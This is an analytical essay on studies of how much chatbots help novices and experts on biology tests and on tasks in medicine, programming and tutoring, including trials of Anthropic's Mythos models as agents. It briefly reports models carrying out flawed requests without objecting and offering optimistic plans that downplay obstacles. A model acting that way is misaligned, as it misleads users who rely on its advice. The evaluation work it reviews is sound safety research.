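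The most detailed criticism of the study is *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots. It objects that 17 percent is still a low level of competence and that the headline overstates the evidence. Zhang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

Strict marking explains part of the low scores. On the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, each question came with several statements, and an answer earned credit only if it selected every true statement and no false one. A guess would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 on a question with ten. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer would have needed to become correct. On that more lenient measure, people with chatbots were ahead at every half-hour check.

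A score of 17 percent is low, but experts also scored low on these tests. Working without AI, they scored 22.2 percent on the virology test and 31.0 percent on the pathogen test, less than the novices with chatbots scored on either. The experts did better than the novices on molecular biology, with 32.5 percent against 25.3. The comparison favors the novices, who could spend an hour and a half on each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

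### The realised share on real questions

| Test | Internet arm | LLM arm | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Dashes mark scores that Zhang and colleagues do not report. The realised share is how much of the gap to the model's own score people closed. Only the pathogen test has all three numbers needed to calculate it. The result is (41.3 − 10.4) / (41.1 − 10.4), or 1.01, which means the novices did as well as the average model.

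That result may be less good than it sounds, because the average includes weak models and people in the LLM arm could choose the strongest. If the best model had scored 50 percent on the pathogen test, the realised share measured against it would have been 0.78.

The internet arm's scores are missing for molecular biology and LAB-Bench, but we can still calculate an upper limit for the realised share on each test. When a model outscores the people using it, the share is largest if the internet arm scored zero, and falls as that arm's score rises. On molecular biology, the share can therefore be no more than 25.3/49.2, or 0.51. If the internet arm scored 10 percent, as it did on the pathogen test, the share would be 0.39. On LAB-Bench the limit is 0.70, but people can score by guessing, since each question has a single right option. If the internet arm got a quarter of the questions right,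 the share would be 0.48. The novices therefore probably obtained less than half of what the best model could have added on these two tests.

Another study makes it possible to estimate the realised share for virology. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models and found that o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions from the same virology test. Twice the experts' 22.2 percent would be about 44 percent, which gives a realised share of a little under 0.6. The two studies didn't use the same questions, so this is only a rough estimate, but it falls between the results for the pathogen test and those for molecular biology.

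People beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, describes the exam as 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Zhang and colleagues think the result suggests that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions.

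There are more mundane explanations for the people's lead over the best model. The study used only 18 questions from this test. The people's 27.8 percent equals five right answers out of 18, and the model's 21.1 percent is about four, so the lead may amount to one question. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full on the internet, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for this test early. Those posts would not have raised the models' scores if the models answered without searching.

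### Copying the answer would often have worked better

In this study, experts had already put the problem into words, which a beginner in the laboratory had to do before a chatbot could help. A participant could paste the whole question, including its statements, into a model and submit its answer. On molecular biology, doing only this with the best model would have got about 49 percent of the questions right. The participants spent up to 90 minutes on each question and got about 25 percent right.

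They could have lost right answers in several ways. Nobody told them which model was best at molecular biology, and the researchers learned this only from the marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a third of all messages, and the rest went to other models, some of them weaker. Scale AI's summary claims only that the best standalone model often outperformed people, while the abstract refers to standalone models in general. Part of the shortfall on these tests therefore came from choosing a model without knowing the scores, rather than from using a model badly.

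Other participants may have broken the question into parts. One participant in the molecular biology test described asking a model for a procedure, comparing it with the answer choices, and then asking for facts to rule some choices out. This method is sensible, but it is at a disadvantage under all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a model judges all six statements in a question correctly, and the participant changes each judgement with a probability of 10 percent. The complete answer will still be correct only 53 percent of the time, although the participant agrees with the model on nine statements out of ten on average. Changes can also make a wrong answer right, but only if they correct every mistake in it.

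If this happened often, the participants lost credit for whole questions over small disagreements and weren't especially bad at using chatbots. The gap would also be partly a product of the test, since a biologist with one wrong belief about a technique is not as badly off as one with six. The models' own scores on the more lenient measure would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report that measure only when comparing the two human groups.

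The conditions also differed in other ways. The models answered the written questions without worked examples, whereas people had time, a search engine and more than one model to consult. People should have had the advantage but still did worse, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that they weren't getting the best available answers. The study gives less support to any particular explanation.

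### The longest task

Scale AI's summary suggests that the largest gains came on longer, more complex tasks. On one coding task that fits that description, the LLM arm averaged 77.8 percent and the internet arm 16.7 percent. About 15 people did each coding task, so these scores may represent seven successes out of nine and one out of six. The LLM arm also did better on a second coding task, and nobody in either arm scored any points on the third.

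The study's longest task, a virology design problem, was an exception to the pattern. The LLM arm scored 53.4 percent and the internet arm 58.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with about 15 people. The LLM arm did better on one of the six parts and worse on three, and its scores fell slightly as the task went on. Because assistance produced no gain, the realised share is not worth calculating here.

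Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that they gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based, and two hours to read it. A chatbot could have helped participants find that paper. Once they had it, the work was mostly careful reading, which they could do alone. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that in other trials, too, a model's measured help depends on what the researchers give both arms at the start.

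The models' scores on this task are not comparable with the people's. The four models that attempted it alone did not receive the paper and had to search for the literature, though they generally found it. Two of the four refused most or all of the questions, and each refusal counted as zero. If the other two had scored 60 percent, the average for all four would have been about 30. The researchers also left out of the people's instructions a required section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part, so they marked people on the remaining seven and the models on all ten. The novices beat the average model on this task, but that is weak evidence of how well they used chatbots.

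### Checking, doubting and copying

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to write at least a paragraph about each task after finishing it. From these reflections, they estimate that 83.1 percent of participants with chatbots checked a model's output at least once, and that 51.9 percent were unsure at some point which of several models to believe.

This kind of doubt can be sensible. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers to a virology question and looked for evidence elsewhere. Claude's answer seemed to miss a problem that Gemini's identified, so trusting Claude would have been a mistake. Checking a correct answer only takes some time, unless the person then rejects it, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected correct answers.

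Many participants relied on the models. In 80.5 percent of cases they asked for a direct answer at least once, for example by pasting in the question. One participant on the pathogen test wrote that they got past difficulties either by relying on the model or by moving on, and that none of the models had shown any weakness. About three-quarters also asked a model to explain something.

Participants used Deep Research in 37.5 percent of the LLM arm's tasks. The researchers had limited it to one request an hour and advised people to use it sparingly, so the figure is weak evidence that participants neglected the tool. A reflection on LAB-Bench is a clearer sign of unfamiliarity. The participant complained that chatbots were unhelpful for recent information because they couldn't access the internet, but Deep Research could, and a minute of instruction would have corrected the mistake.

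Other reflections show that some participants followed up on unsatisfying answers and others didn't. On the long virology task, one participant got only general suggestions at first, narrowed the request, and then received the details they needed. They checked each number against the original source. Another participant, working on a set of short-answer questions, found o4-mini's replies longer and less clear than they could have been, and said they could probably have asked for simpler ones but hadn't been bothered enough to do it. The researchers picked one reflection at random for each test and arm, so these examples are fair illustrations but far too few to show what was typical.

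Zhang and colleagues also write that greater deference to the models was associated with better scores, and they suggest that under-reliance may explain part of the gap between people and models, as research in other fields has found. They publish no figures for this link, and deference isn't among the behaviours they coded. The link is plausible for molecular biology, where copying the best model would have nearly doubled the average score, but doing the same on Humanity's Last Exam would have lowered it. Any overall link might also arise because people accept a model's answer more readily when the question is easy.

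### Complete confidence and wrong answers

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. Those who said they were 100 percent confident scored about 0.45 on average in the chatbot arm and about 0.35 in the internet arm. If their confidence had been justified, both groups would have scored close to 1.

By this measure, people with chatbots judged their own answers somewhat better. At any stated confidence above 40 percent, they scored higher than equally confident people without chatbots. But they felt sure much more often, with ratings clustered between 90 and 100, while the internet arm's ratings were more spread out. They therefore probably made more confident mistakes, even though each confident answer was a little more likely to be right.

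Some of those mistakes must have come from over-reliance. The best model got about half of the molecular biology questions wrong and the average model nearly six in ten of the pathogen questions, so people who trusted the models will have copied many errors. Models also tend to sound certain, and novices have little knowledge with which to question a confident answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* found that models were badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam. Asking a second model doesn't always help, because models can make the same mistake. One participant felt reassured because the models mostly gave similar answers.

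Other confident mistakes may have come from relying too little on the models. A participant who overrules a right answer after an hour of reading can be as sure of the result as one who copies a wrong answer in a minute, and the confidence ratings don't distinguish between the two. They do show that advising novices to trust the models more would be risky. That advice would have raised scores on the tests where people fell furthest behind the best model, but it would also have led people who were already overconfident to accept more errors.

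### What the reflections can support

A language model sorted the reflections using a codebook of 21 behaviours and feelings, each with a definition and examples. The researchers did not tell the model which arm a text came from, but it could often have inferred this because people with chatbots tended to mention them. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison between the model's codes and a human reader's.

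The paper describes the resulting percentages as shares of the 57 participants, but no whole number of people out of 57 gives 83.1 percent or 51.9 percent. The LLM arm's figures all fit a total of 77 (64 out of 77 is 83.1 percent, and 40 out of 77 is 51.9 percent). The internet arm's figures fit a total of 68.

Those totals may count each person once for every test they took. If so, and if about half of the 47 programmers were in the LLM arm, then roughly 53 of that arm's 77 entries came from the ten people who did the written tests. One careful person could be counted five or six times as someone who checked their answers. The 83.1 percent figure may still be close to the share of novices who check what a chatbot tells them, but it would be a share of entries, based on far fewer people than it seems to be.

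The results also include "LLM refusal", a code that isn't in the codebook. It appears in 24.7 percent of cases in the LLM arm and 22.1 percent in the internet arm, where participants had no model to refuse them. The code may mean that the model doing the coding refused to process some of the texts, in which case behaviour in those texts went uncounted. Otherwise, the coding model recorded refusals in the internet arm that can't have happened.

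Some of the estimated effects are also hard to reconcile with the simple counts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that chatbots increased the share of responses in which people corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, and suggest that error correction may account for the higher scores better than explanations do. Yet only 16.9 percent of the LLM arm's entries contain such a correction. They also estimate that chatbots raised the rate at which people felt overwhelmed by 40 points, but in the simple counts that rate was lower with chatbots (10.4 percent) than without (20.6 percent). The estimates give each test equal weight and leave out questions with few responses, and the researchers warn against using the counts to compare the arms. Even so, discrepancies this large suggest that the estimates are unstable, and the idea about error correction shouldn't carry much weight.

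A more basic weakness of reflections is that people write down only what they remember and think worth mentioning. The codebook counts a check only if the participant explicitly described it, so some checking must have gone unrecorded. Omissions can also make a count too high. 89.6 percent were counted as having had no difficulty with refusals because they mentioned none, and *Novice Uplift?* argues that most of the questions were too harmless to provoke any.

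Chatbots may also have written part of the evidence. Responses in the LLM arm were longer and had more step-by-step lists, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the responses often included text from a model. A chatbot asked to draft a reflection would naturally add that the user had double-checked everything.

The study collected data that could provide better evidence. The platform logged every query except those to Deep Research, and the multiple-choice questions have an answer key, so someone could check whether a model gave the right answer to each question, whether the participant submitted it, and what they did in between. The half-hourly guesses would show how often people had the right answer and then abandoned it. *Novice Uplift?* makes a related complaint that the researchers gave people several models but didn't analyse how participants divided questions among them. It also proposes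 having the same person answer a question first without a chatbot and then with one, to show which answers the chatbot changed, for better or worse.

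## Whether people get better at using chatbots: evidence from medicine, programming and education

The novices in the Scale AI study scored below the models they consulted, as people working with AI often do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. According to a summary from MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations worked best on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content. People who know more than the system can probably tell which of its suggestions to reject, which biology novices often can't do.

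In some later studies, people and AI together did better than either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a model made more accurate diagnoses than both students without one and the model alone, so their realised share was above 1. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooling the answers of people and AI systems gave better results than either gave alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Pooling doesn't require anyone to word a question or decide whether to believe the reply, so none of the benefit is lost in a conversation with the model.

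The best available evidence on whether people get better at using chatbots comes from doctors, programmers, ordinary chatbot users and school students. The researchers who ran the biology trials haven't published figures on how participants' skill changed over time, and an average over many experiments doesn't show whether the people in them would have improved with practice.

### Doctors with and without training

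*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and the proposed next steps.

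The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The realised share was (76 − 74) / (92 − 74), or 0.11. The 95 percent range for the doctors' gain runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so even the largest gain in that range is less than half of the 18 points available. The model's ability did not limit their gain. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that the newer o1-preview scored 97 percent on the same six cases, only 5 points more than GPT-4.

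The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, and they suggest that training doctors to write prompts might help. Other possible explanations are that doctors held on to their first impression of a case or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The researchers had saved chat transcripts from 22 of the 25 doctors with GPT-4, but from these they report only that all 22 used it.

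Doctors who already used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from having GPT-4, while those who used them less often lost half a point. We would expect this pattern if practice helped, but only nine doctors in the GPT-4 group were frequent users. Based on a rough calculation from the published ranges, the difference between the two groups' gains could be anywhere from −8 to 19 points. If the 5-point gain is real, the frequent users still missed most of what GPT-4 could have added.

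A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit among doctors who had taken a course. LUMS, the university in Lahore where some of the researchers work, reports that all 58 doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI tools, including how to recognise when the AI is wrong. Those who could then use GPT-4o averaged 71 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 43 percent for those with only conventional online resources. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

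There is no score for GPT-4o alone, but we can still calculate the minimum realised share. If the model had scored 100 percent, the share would have been (71 − 43) / (100 − 43), or 0.49, and any lower score would make it larger. The Pakistani doctors therefore obtained at least about half of what their model could add, compared with about a ninth for the American doctors.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, interprets results of this kind as a sign that AI support may work better alongside training. The Pakistani trial can't establish this because, as *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* explains, all the doctors took the training before the researchers divided them into groups. The trial measures how access to a model affects trained doctors. Measuring the effect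 of the training would require a group that had the model but no training.

Comparing the two countries introduces several other differences. The Pakistani doctors had a newer model and 75 minutes rather than 60. They also scored far lower without help, and doctors who are unsure about a case may be more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not they have taken a course.

Still, the comparison roughly suggests how much training might help. With a realised share of 0.49, the American doctors would have gained about 9 points instead of 2. This estimate of 7 extra points could be too low, since 0.49 is a minimum, or far too high, if the newer model and the lower starting scores explain most of the difference.

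Gains of a few points can also vary with the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes another GPT-4 trial, in which 92 doctors made decisions about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. The model raised their scores by 6.5 points, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. That is 4.5 points more than in the diagnosis trial, which used a model of the same name, and nearly as large as the gap between frequent and infrequent users.

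Practice may improve users' prompting more than it reduces their distrust. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors were often sceptical because they couldn't see the evidence behind a model's conclusion. An experienced user can ask for that evidence, but still has to be able to judge it.

### Programmers and the first 50 hours

Programmers ought to be good at learning to use AI, since they can run the code it gives them to see whether it works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR study in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. When it was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude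 models.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Almost all the developers had used chatbots before, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. The researchers therefore checked whether the slowdown came from people who were still learning Cursor.

Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The slowdown also stayed about the same when the researchers left out up to the first eight of each developer's AI-assisted tasks. This second check is weaker than it sounds, because leaving out eight tasks per developer removes most of the data. The 16 developers did 136 tasks with AI allowed, an average of 8.5 each, so the remaining tasks come mainly from the developers who did the most.

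The researchers also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent using Cursor. They found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25 percent less time with AI, but one developer did all of those tasks. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduces the apparent benefit beyond 50 hours to roughly zero.

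These results count against the idea that a few days of practice make a large difference. They are weaker evidence about practice in general, because poor use of the AI may have had little to do with the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they relied on. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of code the AI wrote. Becker and colleagues had given them training and periodic feedback, and thought the developers used Cursor about as well as the researchers did. If Cursor could do little to help with these tasks, using it more skillfully would not have made the developers faster.

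The developers also misjudged how much the AI was helping. Before starting, they expected it to reduce their working time by 24 percent. After the study, having used it for many hours, they thought it had saved them 20 percent. People learn from practice partly by noticing what fails, and these developers hadn't noticed that they were slower overall. A novice growing cells gets even less feedback. The cells may die days after a bad instruction, and nothing shows the novice which instruction was wrong.

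Becker and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers who rely on AI for a long time get worse at working without it. AI would then seem to help experienced users more, even if they had become no better at using it. The same could happen in a biology uplift trial if people in the internet arm have lost the habit of using ordinary search engines.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks now took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Tasks took the new developers 4 percent less time with AI, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

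The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster could come from learning or from the better tools the developers had by then, which included agents that can carry out a whole programming task. The comparison with the new recruits is more informative, because both groups worked in the same months. The returning developers saved 14 percentage points more time, even though METR had recruited the newcomers partly from smaller and less mature projects, where AI might help more. With only ten returning developers, however, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the newcomers had also been practising with AI tools in their own work.

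Developers' growing reluctance to work without AI also distorted the results. Some refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without it, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the study measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Future uplift trials in biology could also lose the people who have learned the most about using chatbots, if the keenest users refuse to risk being put in the internet arm.

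Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's own judgement. In another study, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The rise could reflect better tools, more skilled users or more enthusiasm. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

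### Long-standing users and new ones

Company records can show how well people with different amounts of experience use the same generation of models. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude conversations from one week in February 2026, separating people who had signed up at least six months earlier from everyone else. The conversations of the earlier users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

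Part of the difference came from the tasks people brought to Claude. Long-time users used it more for work and asked fewer personal questions, and some kinds of request succeed more often than others. When Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow type of task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also adjusted for the model people chose, their country and what they were using Claude for, the gap was about 4 points.

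Long-standing users went back and forth with Claude to improve a piece of work more often than newer users did, and less often handed over the whole job in one instruction. This difference is consistent with learning, and it is the most direct evidence from any of these fields on whether people learn to follow up.

But these differences could appear even if nobody had learned anything. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who get poor results tend to leave. Suppose half of a group of new users succeed in 75 percent of their conversations and the other half in 51 percent, for an average of 63 percent. If half of the weaker users give up within six months and everyone else stays, the average rises to 67 percent. This 4-point gain is as large as the one Anthropic found, even though no individual has improved.

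Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It had no data on people who had signed up a year earlier but had since stopped using Claude. A study would come much closer to measuring learning if it followed the same accounts from their first week and compared early and late conversations about similar tasks with the same model.

The gap between a complete beginner and an experienced user may be larger than 4 points. The newer group included people with up to six months of practice on Claude, and some of them had probably used ChatGPT for years.

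Another difficulty is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. It could assess whether the user seemed to get what they wanted, but usually not whether the advice worked afterwards. This matters more for a laboratory procedure than for editing a letter, because a user who was satisfied with the advice may find out the next day that the experiment has failed.

### Why students in Tennessee seldom asked for help

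People can improve at using a chatbot only if they use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy's website, where Khanmigo was one click away. Khanmigo gave hints and asked guiding questions but did not supply answers.

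The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to what other research had found for Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. The tutor may have added so little because students seldom used it. In the second year, 96 percent of the 563 students with records tried it at least once, but the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

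| Type of message to the tutor | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to the tutor's own questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Messages unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

The large share of bare answers doesn't necessarily mean students were using the tutor badly, because Khanmigo asks questions and a number is often a reasonable reply. Students also tended to continue a conversation once they had started it. In sessions where they made a mistake and wrote to the tutor, the median was three messages. The more common problem was that students never started a conversation.

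The tutor was free and on the same page as the exercises, and students had compulsory time to use it. In late January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, so students no longer had to click to open it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, so difficulty reaching the tutor was probably not the main obstacle.

Some students may not have known what to ask, as Khan Academy's leaders have said. The suggested prompts should have helped, since they let students ask for help without writing anything, but students still let most mistakes pass. Oreopoulos and Low think the problem is mostly motivation. Asking for help takes effort now for a benefit that may come much later, and struggling students are often reluctant to ask. They draw these reasons from earlier research on education, and the trial didn't measure them. Oreopoulos told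 Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a student who wants to learn from it, but that most students don't use it that way.

Another explanation is that students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. It comes from a newspaper column that EdWorkingPapers, the series that published the study, summarises on its website. The explanation is plausible, as one student told Khanmigo, in the researchers' paraphrase, that there was no point in going on because the answer had already been marked wrong. But every student with Khanmigo had a version that withheld answers, so the trial can't show how many would have kept using one that gave answers.

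Students did not use the chatbot more often over a school year of daily access. Among those still in the remedial programme, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week, so chats per hour of practice fell from about 3.7 to 3.3. The group changed somewhat during the year, because students whose scores improved left the programme and others joined.

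Students also made little use of an AI tutoring programme other than Khanmigo. LA School Report describes a study in which they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

Using a chatbot more often is not the same as using it better, in schools or in a laboratory. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter experiment with more than 6,000 students in the same district, in which some students had to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a study of a reading programme in which encouragement from human tutors increased use without raising achievement.

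### What would carry over to biology novices

Poor prompting seems the most likely of the four behaviours to fade with practice or training. The relevant estimates are small, at around 3 to 5 percentage points for long-standing Claude users and for doctors who often used chatbots. They measure overall success, so some of the gain may come from better judgement of the answers. The eight-week trial had 77 people in its LLM arm, so a gain of 4 points would mean about three more successes, too few to distinguish from chance in a trial of that size.

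Training might improve people's use of chatbots more than practice does, because a course can correct habits they don't notice. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, five times as much as the participants in the eight-week trial. Twenty hours is only about an eighth of the time those participants spent in the laboratory, so a determined novice could easily find time for it.

However, the doctors already knew medicine, so they could describe a patient in the right terms and recognise a diagnosis that made no sense. A course in prompting can teach a biology novice to supply context, attach photographs and ask for sources, but not which detail of a failed experiment matters. Anthropic found in an earlier report that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. If that also holds for laboratory questions, a novice who writes in everyday language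 may receive simpler advice than a biologist would, even if the novice has learned to prompt well.

How many follow-up questions people ask seems to depend heavily on motivation. The Tennessee students were doing compulsory work in a subject they found difficult, and they didn't ask more as the year went on. Claude's long-standing users had chosen both the tool and the task, and they went back and forth with it more than newer users did. Someone trying to make a weapon would be closer to the Claude users, as were the paid novices in the eight-week trial. Encouraging people like these to ask more would probably achieve little, because they already ask often.

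Practice affects trust less predictably. The developers remained too optimistic about AI after many hours of use, while the novices in the eight-week trial lost confidence in chatbots over the summer. Neither group's general opinion matched its results well. None of these studies counted how often people rejected correct answers both at the start and after practice, so we can't tell from them whether under-reliance fades.

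There is even less evidence on whether people learn to stay with a promising approach. Becker and colleagues saw developers respond to bad suggestions by either trying another prompt or giving up and undoing the changes. They don't report whether giving up became less common, or how often another attempt would have worked. Programmers can also undo a failed attempt within seconds, while a novice whose cells have died has to grow new ones, so each attempt takes longer and the novice has fewer chances to learn when persistence helps.

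## Newer models and interfaces that ask less of the user

Newer models and interfaces could make up for users' poor habits. A vague question does less harm if the model asks for the missing details. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, can follow a good idea to the end when a novice would have dropped it too early. Links to sources might make correct answers easier to believe, and a camera might let a model notice a mistake that a novice can't describe. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their 2025 results to models with friendlier interfaces or extra tools.

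Researchers have tested agents and cameras on laboratory problems, though mostly with trained scientists. There is less evidence on clarifying questions and cited sources.

### Vague questions

The models of 2026 seem to handle poor prompts better than those of 2025, as Rodriguez and colleagues found. When a user leaves out details, a model can guess them or reply with a clarifying question. In lab work, a clarifying question is safer because a wrong guess can waste days.

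Clarifying questions help much more when users forgot to mention a detail than when they never noticed it. Suppose a model needs four details to give good advice, and a novice has a 50 percent chance of mentioning each one. The novice's question will include all four only about 6 percent of the time. A novice who forgot to mention the missing details might be able to supply each one 80 percent of the time when asked, which would raise the chance of the model getting all four to about 66 percent. A novice who never noticed them might be able to supply each one only 20 percent of the time, which would raise the chance to only about 13 percent.

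No biology trial has reported whether novices do better with a model that asks more questions. Some volunteers at Los Alamos complained that their model asked too many, so people will probably tolerate only a limited number.

A model also has to object when a request rests on a mistake, and Anthropic's recent system cards suggest some progress on this. In April 2026, Anthropic described a trial in which ten PhD-level biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. Graders noticed that the model had developed some of the participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them. In June, outside testers of Claude Mythos 5 told Anthropic that the model often detected flaws in a request but carried it out anyway. By September, science fellows at Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.1 pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad.

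The fellows still needed to know the subject to ask questions that produced useful answers. Mythos 5.1 also tended to give optimistic plans that played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, after which it readily changed its advice. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. A novice who doesn't ask follow-up questions would therefore still be at a disadvantage. Anthropic thinks some of these faults may be worse in the version it tested, which had its safeguards removed.

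These are testers' impressions, and the cards don't include counts of how often each model objected to a bad idea. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological), complains that Anthropic's panels may have included fewer than ten experts and that no outside organisation checked the conclusions. If the panels were that small, a change between April and September could come from the experts as much as from the model.

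### Agents that do the whole task

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices who consulted them, so one obvious remedy is to let the model do the work. Anthropic tried this in a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, partly to test whether an agent with more tools would close the gaps it had seen in earlier trials between what models could do and what people got out of them.

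PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
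| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six other biologists, who had only the internet, wrote significantly worse protocols than the Mythos Preview group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may be why it did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6.

The agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the people using the same model, a difference that could easily be chance with five runs. If the internet arm averaged eight failures, for example, the realised share would be (8 − 4.3) / (8 − 4.0), or about 0.93. These biologists seem to have used most of what the model could do, unlike the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. Their training is a likely reason, but they also had a newer model. Anthropic's agent may also have fallen well short of the best Mythos Preview could do, which would make the realised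 share look too high.

The result is more worrying when the user is a novice. Every agent run scored at least as well as the median biologist with the same model, so a novice with no prompting skill who gave the task to such an agent might get a protocol about as good as one from a PhD-level biologist. The novice would still have to describe the task properly, which Anthropic did for the agent in this trial.

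The beginner would also have to deal with the agent's mistakes. Each of its protocols still contained three to five critical failures, while the best protocol by a biologist using Mythos Preview contained two. The agent's runs fell between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the 12 biologists in that group, so about two of them beat its best run. Some people could evidently still improve on the agent's work, but they were trained biologists, not beginners.

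An agent's persistence is useful only when its plan is sound. The novices who used the wrong materials for cloning in the eight-week trial needed to change their approach. Expert testers told Anthropic that Mythos 5 favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it recovered poorly when someone pointed out its errors. Even a persistent agent can't follow up on an experiment unless the user tells it what happened at the bench.

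### A chatbot expert on every team

Another way to make up for a biologist's lack of skill with chatbots is to provide a skilled operator. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which it paired each of six PhD-level biologists with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to work out, using Claude Mythos 5, how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

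Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The ranking is weak evidence that generalists did better, because if all six teams were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five.

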